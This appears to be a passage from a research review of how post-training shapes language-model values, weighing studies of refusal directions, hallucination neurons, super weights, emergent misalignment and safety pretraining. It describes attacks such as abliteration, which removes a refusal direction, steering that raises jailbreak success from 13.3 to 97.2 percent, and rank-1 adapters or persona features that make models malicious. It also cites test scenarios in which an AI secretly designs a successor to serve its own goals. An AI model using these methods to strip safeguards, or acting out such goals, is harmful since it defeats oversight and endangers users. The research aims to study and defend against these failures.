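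Part of what prompting adds is shared across values. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one, and the differences pointed in broadly similar directions. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests with system prompts that encouraged it to comply. Adding the average difference raised the success rate of these attacks on one benchmark from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. Adding it also worked in base models, so a general tendency to follow prompts probably predates post-training.

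### The partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings about politics, history, science and everyday matters to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared their partisan scores. A prompt's score is *h* · *w*, where *h* is the model's activation, and positive scores are on the Republican side. The direction *w* comes from a classifier trained in earlier work on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats by the Instruct version's activations at layer 18.

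| Partisan score | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The variance fell by a factor of about 11. The text changed too. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil liberties group, while the Instruct version described both organizations from the outside.

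Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that responded to recognizable political talking points. These features were sometimes active in the base model but stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct version. Adding either of two such features to the base model's activations made its text partisan, while the Instruct version's answers stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

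The finding that the range of scores shrank is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Because *w* came from the Instruct version, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, as Tam acknowledges. Showing that the direction existed before post-training would take a classifier trained on the base model. Tam also points out that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both versions, as a sign that the representation still responds. But that follows from arithmetic. Adding α times a feature's direction *d* changes the score by

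(h + αd) · w − h · w = α(d · w)

and the right-hand side does not depend on *h*, so the shift would be the same in any model.

"Cut" is also too strong a word, because the earlier work found that adding the full partisan direction makes the Instruct version write partisan text. At the highest strength Tam used, the full direction moved the score by 12 points, and no single feature moved it by more than 1.5. Adding a single feature may have been too weak an intervention.

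The compression may not be specific to politics. Across all 84 prompts, the Instruct version used 244 distinct features and the base model used 706, so the Instruct version's activations may have narrowed in many respects. Measuring the spread along some non-political directions would show whether it shrank more along the partisan direction.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier on a single attention head of Llama-3.1-8B identified political leaning with 0.90 accuracy. To shift the model's answers, however, the researchers steered 256 heads, a quarter of the total, though fewer might have been enough.

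### A mask or a new stance

Whether this compression is an add-on depends on why the base model's scores ranged so widely. A base model continues a text in whatever voice the opening suggests. This one argued for abortion access as a right and called Medicare for All a disaster, so its range probably reflects the variety of writers it can imitate. If so, it had no single leaning to hide, and post-training gave it a consistent stance for the first time. If the base model instead had political views that post-training hid, neutrality would be a layer on top of them. The first reading seems better, although the model can clearly still write as a partisan after post-training.

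Other evidence suggests that post-training moves a model's values as well as narrowing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers covered a smaller range than the base model's, and their average position also moved. Post-training shifted Qwen models almost straight toward the human average, but it shifted earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. A layer that only muted existing values would not obviously move a model's average position.

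Neutrality also affects answers outside politics. When asked for the best way to cook a steak, the base model recommended searing it, while the Instruct version began by calling it "a matter of personal preference". Tam uses this prompt as a non-political control on which the two versions hardly differ, but the hedge suggests that political neutrality is part of a general manner of answering. It would then be a trait that appears late in training but affects answers on many topics.

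Evidence on whether trained values persist is mixed. In one set of results from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), prompts reversed a model's trained preferences at most 14 percent of the time, a steering direction reversed them at most 20 percent of the time, and further fine-tuning reversed them between 9 and 93 percent of the time. The content of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was taught compassion for animals between pretraining and post-training. Training it on coding afterward preserved the compassion, but training it to be helpful eroded it.

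### Values under test

A model's answers to a questionnaire can differ from what it does when values conflict. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten assistants a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values, then dilemmas that set those values against each other. Benevolence and tradition had higher priority in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire in all ten models, while conformity and power had lower priority in nine. Two other behavioral tests address integration more directly.

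The Deep Value Benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues tests whether models extend a value to new situations by pairing the value with a surface feature and then swapping the pairs. Its "training" consists of 5, 20 or 40 examples in the prompt, so no weights change. The rate at which models followed the value stayed at about 0.30 regardless of the number of examples. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to follow the value raised it only to 0.33.

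A model that rarely follows the value isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. A user who always chose the formal, harmless option might care about formality or harmlessness. In one study that validated the benchmark, people were told which value the user held and predicted a choice. In another, they matched each option to a stated combination of value and surface feature. Neither study measured how often people would follow the value given only the examples. The result with explicit instructions is more informative because the instructions make the aim clear. Models also did well on the validation tasks, which named the values, so their difficulty seems to be in inferring a value from choices.

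*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how 24 models behave when good behavior has a downside. It used 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, many with several turns of escalating pressure. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator and pushes the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human scores on a sample of 50 scenarios.

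Petrova and Burden then looked for the weighted combination of the 37 scores that varied most between models. This factor explained 60.2 percent of the variance, and the next explained 7.8 percent. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others. The exception was self-preservation, which had almost no relation to the factor (loading of −0.11).

The factor describes differences between models, not the structure inside any of them, so it doesn't show that one integrated value is behind many behaviors. Developers who invest more in post-training may improve many behaviors separately, which could produce the same factor. Capability also accounts for about half of the variation in the factor (a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models). And with fewer models than behaviors, the factor may not be stable.

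Nobody appears to have related scores like these to concentration in the same models. Petrova and Burden did not examine components, and Qwen3-14B is the only model in their study that Han and colleagues also used. But about half of the 24 models have downloadable weights, so researchers could measure how few heads or directions control refusal or sycophancy in each of those. If concentration is a sign of an add-on, the models with the most concentrated behaviors should give way most easily under pressure. The comparison would have to account for model size, because larger models tend to be more capable and, in Pandey's experiments, depended less on a small set of heads for sycophancy.

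## Small parts with broad effects

Some of the smallest parts that researchers have identified in neural networks influence a wide range of behaviors, and a few are necessary for everything the model does. If concentration were a sign of an add-on, these parts should have the narrowest effects.

### Hallucination neurons

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. At Tsinghua University, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that are more active when it happens. They asked six chat models each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting that it didn't know. For each neuron, they computed

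contribution = length of the vector the neuron writes / length of the MLP layer's whole output

and averaged it over the tokens that contained the answer itself. They then trained a classifier to recognize false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed the weights of most neurons to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight made up between 0.001 and 0.035 percent of the total, which comes to about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

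On new trivia questions, these classifiers distinguished true answers from false ones with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The original classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that do not exist. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43 percent, worse than guessing.

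Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted false information from the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, or answered a harmful request disguised to get past its refusals. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not smoothly in every model. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful or unsafe.

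The effects are broad but modest. Going from silencing the neurons to tripling their activity raised compliance by an average of about 9 percentage points in the three smaller models and 7 in the three larger ones. The test with false information is also ambiguous. Its prompts ask the model to answer from the supplied text, so a higher score may simply mean that the model follows instructions better.

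Gao and colleagues also asked when the neurons acquired this role. Classifiers trained on the chat models detected false answers in all six corresponding base models at rates well above chance. Post-training had also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. They averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small, near the top of a stability ranking where 0.5 is typical, but not far above 0.58 in some other models. The base-model experiments tested only whether the neurons predicted false answers, so they don't show that the neurons already promoted compliance before post-training. But a signal that tracks hallucination existed by then, and it is as concentrated as anything found for refusal.

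### What the classifier selected

Gao and colleagues penalized the sum of the classifier's weights, which makes the set so small but also makes its membership somewhat arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The penalty is 2 however that weight is divided, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron the classifier keeps. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights would be 4 if one neuron had all the weight but only 2 if they shared it equally, so the classifier would keep both.

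Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested how much this matters in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked well. In Gemma, a classifier based on eight neurons ranked a false biomedical answer above a true one 97 percent of the time. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the selected sets of neurons overlapped only moderately, and the squared penalty ranked mostly different neurons at the top.

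Which neurons were selected also depended on the question set. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, while the biomedical set and a set of web search questions shared none. Yet the classifier trained on web search questions worked on biomedical ones, with a ranking score of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Both sets of neurons evidently come from a larger group whose members carry much the same signal, so more neurons take part than the tiny percentage that suffices for prediction.

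The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence on detection. Silencing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, and silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2. Cavus and colleagues say the statistically significant drop confirms that the neurons control behavior. But if the neurons caused hallucinations, silencing them should have made the model more accurate. The model may have declined to answer more often, which they scored as an error. Damage to the model's general ability could also explain the drop, and they did not check for it.

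*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that neither silencing such neurons nor tripling their activations noticeably changed the rate of false answers in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the neurons reliably indicate hallucination but can't be used to change it. The evidence for an early origin is stronger than the evidence for broad control. However, neither follow-up repeated the four compliance tests, so the neurons might still affect compliance without affecting ordinary factual errors.

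### Parts that everything depends on

A few other components leave much less doubt about their effects. Researchers usually measure those effects with perplexity, which summarizes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log P(next token))

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would raise perplexity at least tenfold. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero in that order until the model failed.

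Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested even smaller parts. Yu and colleagues had reported that deleting certain individual weights, which they named super weights, could ruin a model. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed and got the same result in all five models they tried. The table shows examples from both studies.

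| Model | Parts set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 neurons | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 neurons | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 neurons | 7.4 | 101 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.1 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 weights | 9.6 | 42,024 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.1 | Too large to compute |

After losing its three neurons, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored zero on all seven tests of ability, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. Gemma-7B was the most extreme case, with its perplexity rising from about 10 to more than 10²¹. Blind guessing would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand tokens, so the damaged model was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

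These neurons can compensate for one another. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, masking any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million. As with the OR gate described earlier, a search that masked them one at a time would have missed all four.

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the largest weights in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. This result probably reflects their search method more than an absence of super weights. Size alone does not identify a super weight, and the original method looked for weights that produce unusually large activations. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in three of the five models or close variants of them, including the same Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct model.

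The parts a model depends on most can be poor places to teach it something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked super-weight positions in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a school science test fell from 61 to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64 percent. As with facts, the places where a model is most vulnerable are not necessarily the places where training can best change it.

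### Supports and functions

A defender of the add-on inference could reply that these parts only keep the computation in a workable numerical range and don't implement any behavior themselves.

There is good evidence that small parts of a model can have broad effects. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. Many heads put most of that surplus on the first token, which then serves as an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces this effect in one model to a single early-layer neuron, which responds strongly to the first token and writes very large values into a few coordinates of *h*. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a model typically has fewer than ten of these massive activations,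 each a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they make the first token attract attention from almost any position. Yu and colleagues traced such outliers to super weights.

Massive activations hardly vary with the input, so they can supply a constant that the architecture otherwise lacks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they do not form when researchers build that constant into a network as an explicit set of parameters. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes similar interventions that shift or remove attention sinks. If a designed constant can replace a trained part, that part probably contains little specific knowledge.

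Qin and colleagues deny that their neurons are merely outliers in scale, because masking them does the same damage at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but a network can depend on a very large value at any precision. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) provides better evidence against a purely passive role. Removing attention sinks completely made models worse, but weakening them moderately made models better, so the sinks seem to carry some useful information. However, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which suppressing massive activations did no harm in some models.

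The reply is mostly right about what these parts are, but the inference still fails. Refusal, arithmetic and grammar in Qwen2.5-72B all depend on the same three neurons, so by the plain definition of concentration, every behavior of that model is concentrated. To exclude such cases, one has to require that a part matter to one behavior and little else, as Wei and colleagues did when they set aside the weights that ordinary tasks need. That is a requirement of low collateral damage, which is a separate marker from concentration. Once that requirement is applied, the number of components adds little evidence about whether the behavior is an add-on.

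### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Small changes to a model can also have broad effects without breaking it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite rates of roughly 20 percent of answers for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7 percent for an open Qwen model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, so the apparent purpose of the answers mattered as well as the flawed code.

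In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although a reward is only a score and contains no examples of malicious speech.

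The change behind the effect can be very small. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds

ΔW = s b aᵀ

where a and b are vectors and s is a fixed scale. For an input x, it adds s(a · x)b to the output, so it can only push along the one direction b, by an amount that depends on how far x points along a. For a matrix of 5,000 by 14,000, the adapter has 19,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 70 million in the matrix. It is not small in every sense, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which uses the same kind of setup, sets the scale to 256, so a few numbers can have a large effect. Across their experiments, Turner and colleagues got models of 14 billion parameters to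 give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo's team subtracted the mean activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several different misaligned models made them behave better.

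Wang and colleagues asked what such a direction represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, using part of its pretraining data, to get 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, took the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each. Ten features strongly affected misalignment both when added and when subtracted. Adding the strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, this feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others activate on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

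Different features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models activated these features in different mixtures, and no model's pattern of misconduct matched that of a single feature. One feature can therefore control much of the behavior without accounting for all of it.

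### Erosion or amplification

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that emergent misalignment occurs because narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training and exposes the unaligned model underneath. If so, the safety training was only a thin layer, which would favor the add-on view.

Two results count against this, both from experiments in which Wang and colleagues repeated their supervised training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Before training on the bad data, this model showed some narrow misbehavior but no general malice, so lacking safety training is not enough to cause broad misalignment. After training on the bad data, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the effect does not depend on having safety training to remove.

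Drake and Eberstadt tested the explanation more directly by measuring how fine-tuning moved the activations of Qwen2.5-32B along two axes, one from the base model to the chat model and the other from aligned to misaligned answers. After training on code, whether secure or insecure, all the chat models moved back toward the base model by a similar amount. Only the models with adapters trained on insecure code also moved toward misalignment, and only they gave misaligned answers at a notable rate. The first axis covers everything that post-training changed, so movement along it could still include a loss specific to safety. But a general return to the base model doesn't explain the misaligned answers.

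The same study found that more restricted training could have broader effects. The table compares training adapters of different ranks with training every weight, all on the same insecure code. The cosine measures how closely the overall shift in activations matched the direction of misalignment.

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4 | +0.17 |
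| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1 | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3 | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3 | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn the particular coding flaws, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona that happens to make insecure code more likely. Under this explanation, training every weight provides enough capacity to learn the narrow task itself. The pattern may not generalize, since 7- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same family showed no such peak at low rank.

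Other training data, consisting of bad medical advice, produced broad effects without a concentrated change. When researchers trained all of a model's weights on this data, about 22 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they kept only the strongest parts of the weight change, only some of the misalignment remained, and it grew steadily as they restored more parts. So a rank-1 change and a widely distributed one can both alter behavior across unrelated subjects, and the breadth of the effects can't be predicted from the size of the change.

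### A switch and what it switches

A rank-1 adapter has far too few numbers to encode fraud, insults, plans for world domination and all the ways a malicious character might answer a new question. The model must already have been able to produce these things. The adapter works more like a railway switch, which moves a few meters of rail to send a train to another city on existing track.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features and got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them to nearly normal behavior. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Drake and Eberstadt also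 detected the misalignment direction in the base version of their Qwen model. They caution that the pretraining text may include output from earlier assistants, a caution that also applies to refusal in recent base models.

But pretraining does not supply everything the behavior needs. Adding the direction to the base model mostly made its text incoherent. When Drake and Eberstadt added one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. They conclude that a base model can represent the persona without being able to express it reliably. Post-training seems to provide some of what a model needs to express the persona as an assistant. This fits the theory that post-training selects a character from those the base model can portray, though it suggests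 post-training does more than select.

Different kinds of training data may also cause misalignment through different directions. Directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, after a correction for directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. Repeated training runs on the same code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Erasing the medical model's own direction in its most sensitive layers cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, while erasing the code model's direction instead had no such effect. This seems to conflict with the finding by Soligo and colleagues that one direction works across models, but directions may overlap more for some kinds of training data than for others.

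A switch also doesn't necessarily work equally well both ways. In an informal experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, erasing one direction raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding that direction to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size also lowered it, to 12. Countering a direction during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the misalignment direction while it learned from bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers afterward rose from 24 to 50 percent, apparently because training compensated for the push.

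Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that can turn refusal on and off. That direction cannot contain the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous request or explain why it is dangerous. Post-training could have added the direction while relying on a large structure from pretraining for that knowledge. The experiment measures only the size of the part that triggers refusal, so it doesn't show that refusal as a whole is an add-on.

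But a large structure behind the switch does not make refusal a value either. The same model can act as a villain or a conscientious assistant, so which one appears, and how dependably, matters more. Emergent misalignment is discouraging on this point, because training on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to change GPT-4o's conduct on unrelated subjects. The change was also easily reversed. Wang and colleagues lowered the model's misalignment score to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5 percent with as many examples of good health advice. Neither the good conduct nor the bad persisted well through further training in this model, even though both drew on much of what it had learned.

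## Whether earlier or reasoned training spreads refusal out

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, whose developers chose the data, methods and order of training together. A more direct test of the add-on inference is to teach refusal in different ways and compare the resulting models' internals. If concentration is a sign of late, separate training, refusal should be less concentrated in models that learn about harm during pretraining than in models that learn about it only afterward. Teaching a model why a request is harmful might also make refusal less concentrated, since a reason connects to more of what the model knows than a stock apology does.

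### Safety data in pretraining

In 2025, Maini and colleagues released Safety Pretraining, a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that learned about harm from their pretraining text. The models share one architecture but differ in their training data. One trained on raw text and another only on text rated as safe. The rest also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, and for some of these models the data included tags marking harmful content, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, or both.

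In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well refusal in six of these models survives "abliteration", the removal of a refusal direction from a model's activations. Each model answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without the direction, and ChatGPT-5 judged which answers were refusals.

The model trained only on filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts at first, but it lost many of those refusals when the direction was removed. Models also trained with tags or refusal dialogues lost fewer, and the model trained with every ingredient lost the fewest. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining ingredients spreads safety cues across a model's representations, making the cues harder to erase.

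They inferred this spread because refusals survived, rather than measuring it. They removed only one direction, so a model with only two separate refusal directions would also have passed the test. They also used only 50 prompts, so a refusal rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Another result doesn't fit the explanation. Qwen3, an ordinary chat model included for comparison, lost none of its refusals, while Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 lost some. Either ordinary training can also produce resistant refusals, or the procedure failed to find Qwen3's refusal direction. The second possibility is plausible because, as the paper describes the procedure, the researchers centered the harmful and harmless prompts on their separate averages before looking for a direction. That cancels the difference between the two averages, which is what Arditi and colleagues' method measures.

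The paper also calls "refusal-only" training fragile, but no model in the series had refusal dialogues as its only safety data. The model trained on both refusal dialogues and rewritten text was fairly robust. So the study gives some reason to think that varied safety data makes refusal harder to remove, but little evidence about where the refusal is located.

### Training on reasons

Similar resistance can come from post-training alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained three small chat models on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. It reports that the models still refused 91 to 97 percent of harmful requests after their refusal direction was removed. Its explanation is that ordinary refusals are short and uniform, so they leave a compact trace that is easy to remove.

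The refusals might have moved to a later point in the answer instead of spreading out. When a model normally starts with "I'm sorry", the computation that determines refusal has to happen before the first word, which is where researchers usually look for the direction. That computation can happen several sentences later if the model starts with a neutral overview. The evidence is also mixed on whether removing the direction harms other abilities. Removing it lowered one Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test from 59.6 to 54.4 but barely changed a larger Qwen model's score.

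Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined the models' internals more directly. They taught refusal to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: by imitation of example answers, by imitation of answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and by ORPO, a form of preference optimization. The data were closely matched, but both kinds of imitation used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO, which needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, used 11,179.

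They computed a refusal direction r at every layer and compared its length with the typical length of the activations there, because activations grow as they pass through the network:

relative size = length of r / average length of *h*

In Llama and Qwen, the relative size peaked in the middle layers after plain imitation or preference optimization. After training on reasons, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and preference optimization were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasons distribute refusal across layers.

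When measured by patching, by contrast, Llama's refusals became more concentrated after training on reasons. In the model trained this way, the researchers copied the output of one late MLP layer from a harmless prompt into a harmful one. This alone moved the model 90 percent of the way from preferring a refusal to preferring an answer. After plain imitation, no single component had nearly as large an effect, and the strongest was an attention head that worked against refusal.

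Both results can be true, because a late layer can combine small contributions from many earlier layers. The relative size of r also measures only how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are at each layer, not how much that layer contributes to the refusal. If a model writes out its reasoning first, whether it will refuse may not be determined by the end of the prompt. If the researchers measured r there, as Arditi and colleagues did, the missing peak could mean that refusal is determined later in the text.

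The table shows the models' results on three tests, in percent. The first test uses 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the second 420 requests in seven forms ranging from direct to encoded, and the third 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Training | Disguised requests: harmful answers | Seven forms: harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
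| | Imitation | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Imitation with reasons | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | Preference optimization | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Imitation | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Imitation with reasons | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | Preference optimization | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Imitation | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
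| | Imitation with reasons | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | Preference optimization | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Preference optimization gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in every case, although its lead over training on reasons in Qwen's second test is too small to be meaningful. A summary in the paper's appendix attributes the largest reduction to training on reasons, but these figures contradict it. Training on reasons helped more with harmless requests. The Gemma model trained this way refused almost none of them, while the other two trained versions refused about a third.

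*Refuse without Refusal*, another 2026 paper, supports the same conclusion. It compared models trained on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained on reasons alone wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests, whether the safety data had 256 examples or 2,048. We would expect a model that cared about harm to distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous, so this is modest evidence that training on reasons teaches something closer to a value.

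### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that three desirable properties of safety training conflict. Refusal shouldn't depend on a few components, since someone could disable them. Making a model safer shouldn't weaken its other abilities. And developers should be able to correct mistakes, such as refusing harmless requests, by editing a small part of the model. None of the three training methods achieved all three.

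Steering the Llama models toward refusal at the highest strength reported reduced their accuracy on 200 general questions from around 30 percent to between 0 and 4 percent. The same kind of steering left Gemma's accuracy stable. But Gemma was less accurate after training on reasons, answering 40 to 44 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 53 to 55 percent after plain imitation.

Whether spread conflicts with easy correction depends partly on definitions, because refusal can be spread across many components and still be partly correctable along one direction to which they contribute. In the Gemma model trained by preference optimization, the patched components had fairly even effects on refusal, and steering a single attention head didn't fix the model's refusals of harmless requests. Steering several whole layers away from refusal lowered the rate of these refusals from 31.2 to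 20.4 percent, with only a marginal increase in harmful answers.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly object that training on reasons makes every answer take more compute, because the model has to write out its reasoning. This is a practical drawback, but it isn't one of the three properties. The trade-off is best read as a pattern in nine trained models, and a different method might avoid it.

### Whether early training lasts

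If early training makes good behavior more integrated, the behavior should also survive later training better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on a broader range of behavior than refusal. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. They tested the models in situations with a tempting bad option, such as secretly designing a successor to serve the model's own goals instead of its developers'.

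A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. The rate fell to 9 percent when about 1 percent of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well. It also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the behavior extended at least to new scenarios in the same format. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rates less, to 31 percent on the first set of questions and 22 percent on the second.

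All the models then went through identical post-training on more than two million conversations. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. A large difference survived post-training, but the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so they had little bearing on what the documents had taught. The documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

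Timing mattered surprisingly little. After post-training, models made bad choices 13.2 percent of the time when the documents were added throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent when about a tenth as many were added during the last 1 percent of base-model training. Tice and colleagues' main results cover only behavior, so they don't show whether behavior learned early takes a different form inside the model than behavior learned late.

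Other evidence on persistence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews work on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers add documents of this kind. In one study it cites, the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and in a third, they were weaker once a model had to resist active pressure.

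Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare early and late training more closely in *Beyond Safe Data*. They split pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to produce these verdicts on its own writing and to stop after an "Unsafe" verdict. A control model learned to do this only in post-training.

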